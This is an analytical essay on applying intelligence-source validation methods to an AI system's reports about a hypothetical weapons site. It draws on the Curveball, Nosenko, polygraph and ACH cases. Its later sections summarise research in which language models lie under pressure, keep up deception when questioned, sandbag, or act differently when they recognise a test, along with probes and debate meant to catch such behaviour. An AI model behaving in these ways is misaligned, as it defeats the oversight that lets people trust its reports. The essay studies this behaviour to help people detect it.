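The Army's definition of reliability would also mislead the government here. According to Samet, reliability was an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. That rate depends on the questions as well as the source. If half of the past sites had plants, 80% of the AI's "yes" answers would have been right. An officer could then reasonably call the AI "usually reliable" and expect its next "yes" to have an 80% chance of being right. For State X the chance is only 50%, because plants are less common among sites like this one.

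The calculation also treats the AI's report as a plain "yes", although the AI gave a probability. If it has rarely stated 90%, and mostly for sites that did have a plant, the ratio for a report of 90% could be well above 4. But the AI's answer may add nothing to the evidence behind the original 20%. If officials suspected the site because a satellite photograph showed a large hall, and the AI answers "yes" for almost every site with such a hall, they would count the same evidence twice by raising their estimate after its answer.

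### What a grade for an AI attaches to

The engineer is the same person from one report to the next, even if his access or motives change, but an AI developer can replace a model and keep its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Both models are now old, but a grade based on the March answers would have been wrong for the June version.

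The same model can also behave differently under different instructions. If officials tell it to report any possible sign of enrichment, it will probably answer "yes" more often, both for real plants and for ordinary factories, than if they tell it to avoid false alarms. The grade should therefore apply to a model version with specific instructions, search tools and question wording. If any of these changes, the government should retest the model on a sample of settled questions before carrying over the old grade. But a newer model may have been trained on the inspectors' findings, and could then score well by recalling them.

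Samet suggested rating a source separately for each kind of information it provides. The engineer may know a lot about pumps and nothing about what his country's leader intends. Similarly, an AI could be excellent at tracing shipments and poor at identifying what a building is for, so its record on shipments should count for little when assessing its conclusions about buildings.

Even within one field, easy questions can produce a good record that fails on hard ones. Suppose 80% of the past questions were easy and 20% hard, both among the sites with plants and among those without. The overall figures from the State X case could then look like this:

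| Past questions | "Yes" where there was a plant | "Yes" where there was none | Likelihood ratio | State X probability after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 68% |
| Hard | 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |
| All | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |

On the hard questions, the AI answers "yes" equally often whether or not there is a plant, so its answer should not change anyone's mind. A covert plant is likely to be a hard question because its builders are trying to hide it. The settled cases also tend to be the easier ones, since inspectors find badly hidden plants sooner than well hidden ones. So the government may have a long and accurate record that provides very little evidence about State X. A source that wanted to deceive could exploit this by first telling the truth about small matters.

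Officials need one grade for the document an AI draws on and another for how well the AI finds, translates or interprets documents of that kind. If the AI takes the claim about the pumps from an informant graded E, the AI's good record does not make the informant more reliable. If officials only see a grade for the AI, they cannot tell whether the error in a false report came from the document or the AI.

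People have also begun to let AI systems assign the grades. SkillsMP's *Admiralty System for CTI* is a set of instructions for an AI assistant that analyses cyber threats. The assistant grades breach posts, hackers' claims and security companies' reports with a letter for the source and a number for the information, and it must assess the two separately. Army officers had the same instruction and mostly produced matching pairs, so an AI may do no better. Users could test the assistant by giving it the same report many times under the names of trusted and distrusted sources. The letter should change with the name, but if the number changes too, the assistant is not assessing the two separately.

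### When the right grade is "cannot be judged"

A new model version with no test results should start with an F. So should an old version when the question is of a kind that nobody has been able to settle. Samet disliked F and 6 because they made it easy for analysts to avoid difficult evaluations. An agency could make these grades less convenient by requiring the grader to write down which record is missing and what test would provide it.

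A report can get a better grade than 6 even if the AI that produced it is graded F. If the State X system found an intercepted order for centrifuge parts, analysts can open the message, look up the firm and compare the delivery address with the site. They might then grade the report F2 without trusting the AI. If the system's 90% figure instead depends on a judgment nobody can follow, and there is nothing to compare it with, the grade is F6.

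An F6 report does not justify raising the probability to 90%, but leaving it at 20% assumes that the AI's "yes" is worthless as evidence. Officials can show a minister how much the probability depends on the missing record by calculating it for different likelihood ratios. It is 20% if the ratio is 1, 50% if it is 4, and 90% only if it is 36.

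## Detecting sources that fabricate or deceive

A good past record gives little protection against a source who tells the truth until the lie matters. A fabricator invents information, often for money or asylum. A double agent pretends to spy for one service while another decides what he passes on. Agencies look for both through source validation, in which officers establish who a source is, how he could know what he reports, why he is reporting it, and whether evidence from channels he cannot influence matches his reports. They also ask him questions whose answers they already know. If they find that he is lying, they send a notice to everyone who received his reports.

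### Identity, access and motive

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories to make biological weapons. The CIA could not question him. The Germans passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The 2002 estimate on Iraq relied heavily on those reports for its judgment about biological weapons.

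In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the agency's human intelligence service had not tried to validate Curveball, because the service saw itself as a conduit for German reports. American analysts believed him largely because his accounts were detailed and technically plausible. Some officials had noticed before the war that he behaved erratically, but the analysts gave this little weight.

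Curveball would have passed a check of his identity, since he was an Iraqi engineer. A check of his access would have been more useful. Investigators who reached Iraq after the invasion found that he had lost his job in 1995, around the time he said the work on the laboratories began. He also had a motive to lie, because he wanted to stay in Germany, but that is weak evidence on its own, since honest defectors want asylum too.

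Analysts had satellite photographs that could have exposed Curveball. He described trucks driving in and out of a building at one site, but photographs from 2001 showed a wall across their path. Analysts supposed that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to mislead them, rather than treating the wall as evidence against their source. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports soon afterwards.

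### Warnings that did not reach the reader

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council about the mobile laboratories and cited four human sources. His claim depended mainly on Curveball, according to official inquiries collected by the National Security Archive. Another source was an Iraqi major introduced to American officials by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

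The major had reported that Iraq decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Soon after his first interviews in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service concluded that he was a fabricator, and the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice warning about him that May. But the agency did not withdraw or mark his original report, which stayed in the files where analysts looked for evidence. It appeared in the October estimate and then in Powell's speech because of a failure in record keeping, after validation of the source had worked.

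Officers can also pass on information despite knowing there is a problem with its source. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that CIA officials had knowingly given policymakers information from Soviet double agents. Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the information had exaggerated Soviet military strength and might have cost the United States billions of dollars.

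### A network with one controller

Corroboration works only if the sources are independent. *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* (Anderson and Van Atta, 1988) reports that Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected through Vienna in June 1987, told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was a double agent. If an officer had checked one of these agents against another, the two could have agreed because the same Cuban service had prepared both.

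Aspillaga's claim also needed checking. A former US counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald in September 1987 that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer and might be misleading the agency. Cuba had broadcast programmes about its double agents that July. US officials dismissed them as an attempt to endanger American diplomats and distract Cubans from problems at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*. Cuba had reason to exaggerate, but its television had shown film of CIA officers and their agents at secret drop sites, which is much harder to dismiss than a claim alone.

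Coffey (2012), reviewing the first edition of *Castro's Secrets* for a CIA journal, says Cuba discovered and turned more than four dozen agents. Cuban intelligence also presented the CIA with recruits who had worked for Cuba from the start. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, counts nearly 100 false recruits across Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union. The evidence for large-scale deception is therefore strong, although the claim about "nearly every spy" rests mostly on Aspillaga.

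The CIA's low opinion of Cuban intelligence probably helped the deception succeed. Latell (2024), in *Castro's Secrets*, quotes a CIA document from the 1960s whose author thought Cubans made "good fighters but poor spies". An officer who believed that would have had little reason to suspect a well-run deception. CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* advises officers who run double agents to know the agent's full past, especially earlier work for other services, and to control his communications. In Cuba, Cuban intelligence knew the agents' pasts and controlled their communications far better than the CIA did.

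### The cost of too much suspicion

Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in 1964. The CIA came to suspect that Moscow had sent him, and held him in isolation for more than three years. *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of US counterintelligence, calls this imprisonment illegal.

John Hart, a retired CIA officer, spent six months reviewing the files with four assistants, then described the case under oath to a House committee in 1978 (HSCA, *Testimony of John Hart*). The interviewer in Geneva at first cabled that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides". Senior officers in Washington then compared Nosenko's account with that of an earlier defector, who believed that the KGB was running a vast plot to deceive the West. The earlier defector's theory prevailed, even though a psychiatrist and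 a psychologist had each diagnosed him as paranoid.

Much of the evidence against Nosenko came from the CIA's mistakes. The supposed transcripts of the Geneva meetings were written from the notes of an officer who spoke little Russian. In them, Nosenko claimed to have graduated from the Frunze Military Academy, roughly the Soviet West Point, but on the tape he had mentioned a naval preparatory school with a similar name. Nobody carefully compared the transcripts with the tapes until 1967. Nosenko also told Hart that he had been drunk at all the meetings and had exaggerated his importance at some of them.

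His information was good. It led the Americans to 52 microphones in their Moscow embassy, 42 of them still working, and to a Soviet spy in a western European government. Richards Heuer, another CIA officer who studied the full file, credited him with leads to about 238 Americans, according to The Washington Times (2007). But officers who thought he was a plant argued that Moscow had given up these secrets to make him believable.

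That argument made it almost impossible for Nosenko to clear himself. His critics counted true information against him, as they would have counted false information. They gave almost every discovery a likelihood ratio of 1 or less, so almost no evidence could raise the probability that he was genuine. They could have avoided this by deciding beforehand which secrets Moscow would never give away. Hart knew of no precedent for the Soviets sacrificing information as sensitive as Nosenko's.

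A CIA study found that the suspicion had also hindered the recruitment of new sources, cast doubt on existing ones, and led officers to distrust even information they could confirm. The agency eventually accepted Nosenko as genuine, though Tennent Bagley, who had interviewed him in Geneva, still argued in a 2007 book that he was a plant.

### How many innocent people a lie detector flags

US agencies also use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be. The examiner can set the test to flag people on slight evidence or only on strong evidence.

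| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The sensitive setting flags about 200 loyal employees for each spy it finds, and the strict one about 20. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, even though it misses eight of the ten spies. Declaring everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time.

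The cause is the base rate, the share of people tested who are spies. The National Research Council also considered a somewhat less accurate test, set to catch half of all liars. If police give it to a group of suspects and half of them are guilty, 81% of those it flags are guilty. If an agency gives it to its employees and one in 1,000 is a spy, only 0.4% of those it flags are spies.

Real polygraphs probably do worse. The committee found 57 studies good enough to use, but all of them concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and most were of poor quality. It also worried that trained spies could learn to pass. It advised agencies to treat a bad result only as a reason to investigate further. Trusting good results too much could also do harm, because an agency might relax its other precautions.

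### Validating an AI source

With an AI, establishing identity is the easiest step. A developer can record a digital fingerprint of the model's files, which a government can use to confirm that the same model produced each report. The government must also identify the documents the model read, because an adversary could have planted some of them.

An engineer has access if he was in a position to see the pumps, but a model has access only to its training data and whatever its tools retrieve. The government can log every document the State X system opened and trace each factual claim to one of them. If the report includes a delivery of forty pumps and that number appears in none of the documents, officials should treat it as a fabrication, whether or not the system intended to deceive.

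Language models invent facts, but researchers have rarely measured how often they do so in intelligence work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of AI for research in public sources and related fields. More than twenty named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured the rate for a complete system, which was 4% under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. If 4% applied independently to each claim in a report with fifty claims, the chance of at least one invention would be 87%. Palmieri and colleagues also found that when systems choose their own tools, developers had tested them only in harmless conditions, with no opponent planting false material.

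Motive is harder to establish. A human source may lie to gain asylum. A model has no such motive, but its training rewarded some answers over others, and its instructions may do the same. A developer who rewarded confident discoveries of weapons sites may have produced a system that finds too many. Researchers also worry that a model could acquire aims of its own during training and mislead people to protect those aims. Officials can ask a human source's former colleagues about motive, but with a model they have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

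The government needs corroborating evidence from a source other than the model. Running the same system again is much like asking another of Cuba's double agents. Officials would do better to check the delivery against customs records the system never saw, or ask for a new satellite pass over the site.

They should also ask the system about sites where inspectors have already established the facts but kept their findings secret, so that it cannot simply recall the answers. The wall at Curveball's site shows why they should write down the correct answer first and count a wrong answer from the system as a failure, however good its explanation.

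If a model version turns out to fabricate, the government needs to find every assessment that used it. The case of the Iraqi major suggests attaching a warning to each of the model's reports and to everything later written from them. This is feasible if assessments record which model version and documents each sentence came from. It will be difficult if analysts have pasted the model's summaries into their own drafts, or if developers have used the old reports to train a newer model.

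### Honesty tests and cross-examination

A wrong answer may come from ignorance or from deceit, and a test of honesty has to separate them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) first asked models a question neutrally to learn what they took to be true. It then asked again in a situation that gave the model a reason to lie, such as working as a publicist for a company in trouble. If the second answer contradicted the first, it counted as a lie. None of the models tested was honest in even half of the cases. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

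The method assumes the neutral answer is sincere. A model that lied about State X in both situations would look consistent and therefore honest. The test also deliberately pressured models, so its results do not show how often they lie in ordinary work.

Interrogators try to catch human liars by asking for more detail and waiting for a contradiction. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tried follow-up questions on o1, an older OpenAI model. Its paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024) reports that once o1 had deceived someone, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to those questions. The tests were artificial, but they give little reason to expect a model to confess when asked.

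OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a confession, a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. The researchers blamed many of the missed confessions on confusion. A model cannot report an error it has not detected, and it could easily fail to detect a mistaken judgment about an enrichment plant.

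The UK's AI Security Institute set up a contest to test whether auditors could detect a model that hides its abilities. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. Taylor and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that the other team could not reliably tell these from the normal models. A little extra training on correct work brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed.

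### Reading a model's internal activity

A polygraph measures bodily responses that can be caused by fear or embarrassment as well as by lying. Researchers can look more directly at an AI model because they can record the numbers it computes as it produces each word. To build a detector called a probe, they collect these numbers while a model is telling the truth and while it is lying on instruction. They find a weighted sum of the numbers that separates the true answers from the lies, then calculate the same sum for new answers and flag those above a chosen threshold.

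In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested a linear probe on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. In some of their tests, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

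The polygraph arithmetic gives one reason for caution. Suppose a government screens 100,000 AI reports, of which 100 are deceptive, with a probe that catches 95% of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag 95 deceptive reports and 999 honest ones, so a flagged report has only a 9% chance of being deceptive. The 1% rate was also measured on ordinary conversation. If the probe wrongly flags 10% of honest reports about covert weapons programmes, the chance falls below 1%. However, investigating a flagged report costs less than investigating an employee, and a false flag doesn't end anyone's career.

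But the base rate is hard to guess for reports from one model. Employees decide separately whether to spy, while thousands of reports from one model version come from the same training, so a tendency to deceive about a subject could affect most of the reports on it or none.

Probes also miss some kinds of lies. In *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four open models to test several detectors, including probes. The detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lies, especially those a reader could not have recognised from the conversation alone. A false report about State X would probably be such a lie, because the officials reading it don't know what is in the building.

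The more lies of this kind the probe catches, the more a clean result should reassure the government. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the State X report is deceptive, and the probe does not flag it. If the probe catches 95% of such lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest reports, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it catches only half, the chance is still about 5%. The government may be unable to use a probe at all, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet usually keeps the model's internal activity private.

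### Models that recognise tests

Some models can detect that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) describes an experiment that gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test example as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. These results predate the current generation of models.

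In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from a user. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and apply written principles against such behaviour. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

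The researchers warned against attributing the whole drop to greater honesty. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and did so more often after the training. When the researchers varied this awareness experimentally, covert actions became less common as awareness increased. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the models recognised a test, and the study could not determine how much.

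A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, because a model that recognised the test would normally have had reason to behave well. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The tests were useful even if they would have missed other faults.

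The State X government can make its tests harder to recognise by mixing settled cases into the system's daily work, in the same format and with the same instructions as live ones. Wrong answers would be a strong reason to doubt the 90%, but right answers should reassure officials only to the extent that a deceptive system would have been less likely than an honest one to give them. A system that lies about very few sites could answer every settled case truthfully, so officials should not raise the probability of a plant merely because the system passed.

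## Testing rival explanations and opposing arguments

An honest AI system, like an honest analyst, can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Analysts often think of one explanation, see that the evidence fits it, and stop looking, even though the same evidence might fit another explanation just as well. Intelligence agencies try to prevent this by having analysts compare several explanations in a table, or by asking somebody to argue against the one they favour.

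### The eight steps of ACH

The best-known table comes from Richards Heuer, one of the CIA officers who studied the Nosenko file. He called his method Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, and published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides it into eight steps:

1. A group of analysts with different backgrounds lists the possible explanations before anyone judges how likely they are.
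2. They list the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't.
3. They draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Taking one item at a time, they mark whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
4. They reword, add or merge explanations, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
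5. They read down the columns and try to reject explanations. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely.
6. They check whether the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those were wrong or misleading.
7. They report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones they think are wrong.
8. They name future events that would suggest things are taking a different course.

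Step 3 differs most from what analysts normally do. Heuer compares it to a doctor reading a thermometer. A high temperature shows that the patient is ill, but it fits so many illnesses that it hardly helps the doctor choose between them. In step 5, analysts count only the inconsistent items because almost any reasonable explanation fits many facts, but one solid fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it.

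Heuer also warns analysts not to reject an explanation merely because they have no evidence for it yet. A well-planned deception, for example, leaves few traces. He says analysts should keep deception on their list of possible explanations until they have disproved it, or at least until they have searched systematically for evidence and found none. Without the second condition, they could hold on to a theory of deception for as long as Nosenko's critics did.

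### A table for State X

Suppose analysts have three items of evidence about the site in State X and are considering two explanations. Heuer allows them to replace the plus or minus in each cell with the probability that they would see the item if the explanation were true.

| Evidence | If it is an enrichment plant | If it is an ordinary factory |
|---|---|---|
| An intercepted order for parts used in centrifuges and a few other machines | 0.6 | 0.1 |
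| No new power line to the site | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No guards at the gate | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the analysts treat every number below 0.5 as inconsistent, the plant has two inconsistent items and the factory has one. By Heuer's count, the factory is more likely.

Bayes's rule, the formula behind the earlier calculations with likelihood ratios, multiplies the numbers in each column instead. The plant gets 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 and the factory 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for the evidence as a whole. If the analysts initially thought the two explanations equally likely, the probability of a plant rises to 73%. If they start from the government's 20%, it rises to 40%. A factory is then still more likely, but the evidence has doubled the probability of a plant, whereas judging by the count, it should have fallen.

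The methods disagree mainly because counting leaves out how strong each item is. The order is six times as likely if there is a plant, while each of the other two items is only one and a half times as likely if there is a factory, yet the count favors the factory. Heuer lets analysts give very strong evidence a double minus, which would produce a tie here. Counting can also hide useful evidence completely. An item with a probability of 0.05 if there is a plant and 0.005 if there is a factory gets a minus in both columns, although it is ten times as likely with a plant.

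Counting also doesn't naturally account for the 20% that the analysts started with. They could enter it as another row, but it would add one minus against the plant, just as 1% would. But Heuer calls the count "only a rough ranking" and tells analysts to go back and consider how much each item should weigh. An analyst who does this carefully will end up using something close to Bayes's rule.

However, Bayes's rule needs good numbers. If an ordinary factory would place such an order 30% of the time rather than 10%, the probability of a plant falls from 40% to 18%. Step 6 should reveal this, because it directs the analysts to the item the conclusion depends on most. Simple multiplication also assumes that the items are independent. If the missing power line and the missing guards both come from one photograph taken before the site was finished, they should count once, and the probability of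 a plant would be 50%.

A missing explanation can matter as much as a wrong number. Suppose an analyst suggests that a rival of State X arranged the order to make an ordinary factory look suspicious. The group gives this an initial probability of 5%, taken from the 80% they had given an ordinary factory, and estimates a 90% chance of seeing the order if it were true. The probability of a plant then drops from 40% to 31%, and the explanation nobody had considered has a 26% chance of being true.

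### What happened when analysts used ACH

Heuer's chapter calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Later experiments give little support for this. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation. Half received half a day of training in ACH and had to use it, and the others worked as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve features were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. Bayes's rule gives a 46% probability that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

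In the ACH group, 36% chose the Conda, compared with 33% of the others. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29. ACH did make the analysts more thorough. In the ACH group, 92% included all twelve features in their work, compared with 68% of the others, and 60% checked how their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with 4% of the others. But only 12% of the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52% of the others.

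Leaving out the tribes' population shares was a serious mistake in this exercise. On the twelve features alone, the Acanda match the man slightly better than any other tribe, but they are the least likely answer because they make up only 5% of the population. Counting inconsistent features doesn't solve the problem either. If an analyst marks a feature as inconsistent whenever fewer than half of a tribe would match the man on it, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five each. In the ACH group, 80% of analysts ranked at least two tribes as equally likely.

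Only 20% of the group followed Heuer's rule of relying on inconsistent evidence alone, and nearly all the rest added up evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts practise it after a short course. Their organisations may not follow Heuer closely either, since a UK Defence Intelligence handbook uses the name ACH for a procedure in which analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

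Real evidence is rarely as exact as the percentages in the tribe exercise. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on vaguer material with 227 Canadian graduates who were not analysts. Participants judged whether people suspected of painting graffiti were gang members or street artists. For each suspect, they had a background check with a result such as "likely a street artist" and claims from two informants with Admiralty Code grades. Before they started, participants said what probability each phrase and grade meant to them, so the researchers could calculate the answers Bayes's rule implied from each person's own reading of the evidence. ACH did not bring participants' judgments closer to those answers.

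ACH may also have made its users less consistent. Each case was paired with another in which the evidence for a gang member and the evidence for an artist were swapped, so a perfectly consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. The ACH group was off by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thought a grade meant a 50% chance of truth, a claim with that grade should not have affected the table, but on average it had about 30% of the effect of a claim that was certain to be true. Three informants making such claims could nearly cancel out one excellent informant. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment from the same year in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were separate evidence,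 which is the same mistake as counting the photograph of State X twice.

Other trials had similar results. In a small study from 2008, ACH reduced bias among people without analytic experience but not among those with it. A trial with 191 law students found no benefit, and only about a third of those trained in ACH said they had used the table. In a companion paper on the British trial, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that ACH made the analysts' probabilities less coherent.

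The method may also try to correct a confirmation bias that many analysts don't have. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets filled-in tables that would lead to different answers depending on which evidence the reader used. About 66% chose as if they had weighed evidence on both sides, 19% as if they had looked only for support, and 15% as if they had looked only for contradictions, which is Heuer's rule. Those who weighed both sides almost always changed their answer when they learned that the supporting evidence came from poor sources. Only a third of those who followed Heuer's rule did so, but that group had just nine people. In a separate study of 161 staff and students at a British university, people relied on supporting evidence less often when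 the explanations ran down the side of the table than when they ran across the top, where Heuer puts them.

These results don't show whether analysts look only for supporting evidence in their daily work, because the researchers supplied all the evidence. An analyst who never searches for contradictory evidence will have none to weigh. In the tribe and graffiti experiments, the researchers also supplied the explanations, so the results could not show whether step 1, which may be the most useful part of ACH, helps people think of explanations they would have missed.

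### The table as a record

Heuer also recommends ACH because the finished table is an audit trail that shows others which explanations the analysts considered and how they interpreted each item of evidence. He insists that the analyst, not the table, makes the decision. On this view, a table with a poor scoring rule could still be useful, because a supervisor who disagrees about State X can point to the 0.1 for the order and ask where it came from.

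The British trial weakens this defence somewhat. Only 64% of the ACH group reached a final conclusion that matched their own revised table. In the other group, the conclusion matched the working in all 16 cases where Dhami and colleagues could check. A reviewer who assumed the table explained the conclusion would often have been wrong. But she could have seen the mismatch and asked about it, which is harder with a few paragraphs of prose.

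### Devil's advocates

A table lets one analyst consider both sides, but a team may fill it in to suit the view it already holds. Some agencies therefore appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Israel's military intelligence service created an office for this purpose after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, explains in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the office could send its papers directly to the head of the service and to senior decision-makers. The office did not keep Israel from being surprised by Hamas in October 2023, though one failure cannot show whether such an office is worth having.

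Experiments on group decisions suggest that devil's advocates help somewhat. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations about a business problem than groups that looked for agreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues later compared people playing the role with people who really disagreed, and reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) that groups came up with better solutions when the disagreement was real. A colleague who is only playing a part is easier to ignore, and may stop objecting when the others look satisfied.

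An AI system can argue against any conclusion, as often as asked. But officials may find its arguments as easy to ignore as those of a colleague assigned to play devil's advocate, and with better reason. A fluent counterargument is no better as evidence than a fluent report. It is useful for the specific points it raises that somebody can check, such as whether another buyer uses the same parts.

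### Team A and Team B

The most famous attempt to argue the other side went wrong. In 1976, advisers to President Gerald Ford complained that the annual US estimates of Soviet nuclear forces understated the threat. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let groups of outsiders study the same secret evidence and write rival assessments. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known group, which assessed Soviet aims. His group came to be called Team B, and the government analysts who wrote the official estimate were called Team A.

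Team B reasonably criticized the official analysts' method, arguing that they counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. But Team B's own conclusions were often badly wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), notes that it expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the true number was 235. Team B also reasoned much as Nosenko's critics had. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that this might mean the Soviets had already deployed one.

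Team A's record was poor too. In the 1960s, the official analysts predicted too few Soviet long-range missiles, and they then overcorrected. A 1989 CIA review found that their estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. So in 1976 they needed someone to argue that they were exaggerating the threat, but Team B argued that they were understating it. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 1978 that Team B's members came from only one part of the range of expert opinion.

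Skill in argument also affected the outcome. When the teams met that November, young CIA analysts had to defend their work against famous professors and former senior officials, and by most accounts they did badly. The final estimate was gloomier than earlier ones, although historians disagree about how much of this was due to Team B. The contest Bush had asked for favored the more experienced debaters, and no one in it defended the view that later proved closest to the truth.

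### Two AI systems before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar contest as a form of scalable oversight. They suggested training two AI systems to argue opposite answers to a question before a human judge who knows less than the systems do, and rewarding the system that convinces the judge. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honesty would become the winning strategy.

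In the State X case, one system might say that only a centrifuge plant would order these parts. Its opponent replies that bottling factories use them too and cites a page in a supplier's catalogue, which the judge can read but couldn't have found. The judge never has to examine the whole argument, because the debate always moves towards the point in dispute. If each claim depends on two others and the chain is twenty levels deep, the full argument ends in about a million basic claims, but the judge checks only the one that the opponent picks because it looks false.

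Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can only check a written proof can settle a class of problems called NP. If the same judge hears two perfect debaters, he can settle a class called PSPACE, which probably contains much harder problems, such as who wins certain board games when both sides play perfectly. They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A program given six random pixels named the digit correctly 59% of the time. When two debaters with different answers chose the pixels, it was right 89% of the time.

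A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limitations by making a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which step is at fault, so the judge has nothing to check. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters.

### Results of AI debates

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now old, but its results show when debate can help. Judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. People chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were correct 76% of the time after a debate and 48%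 without one. The judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

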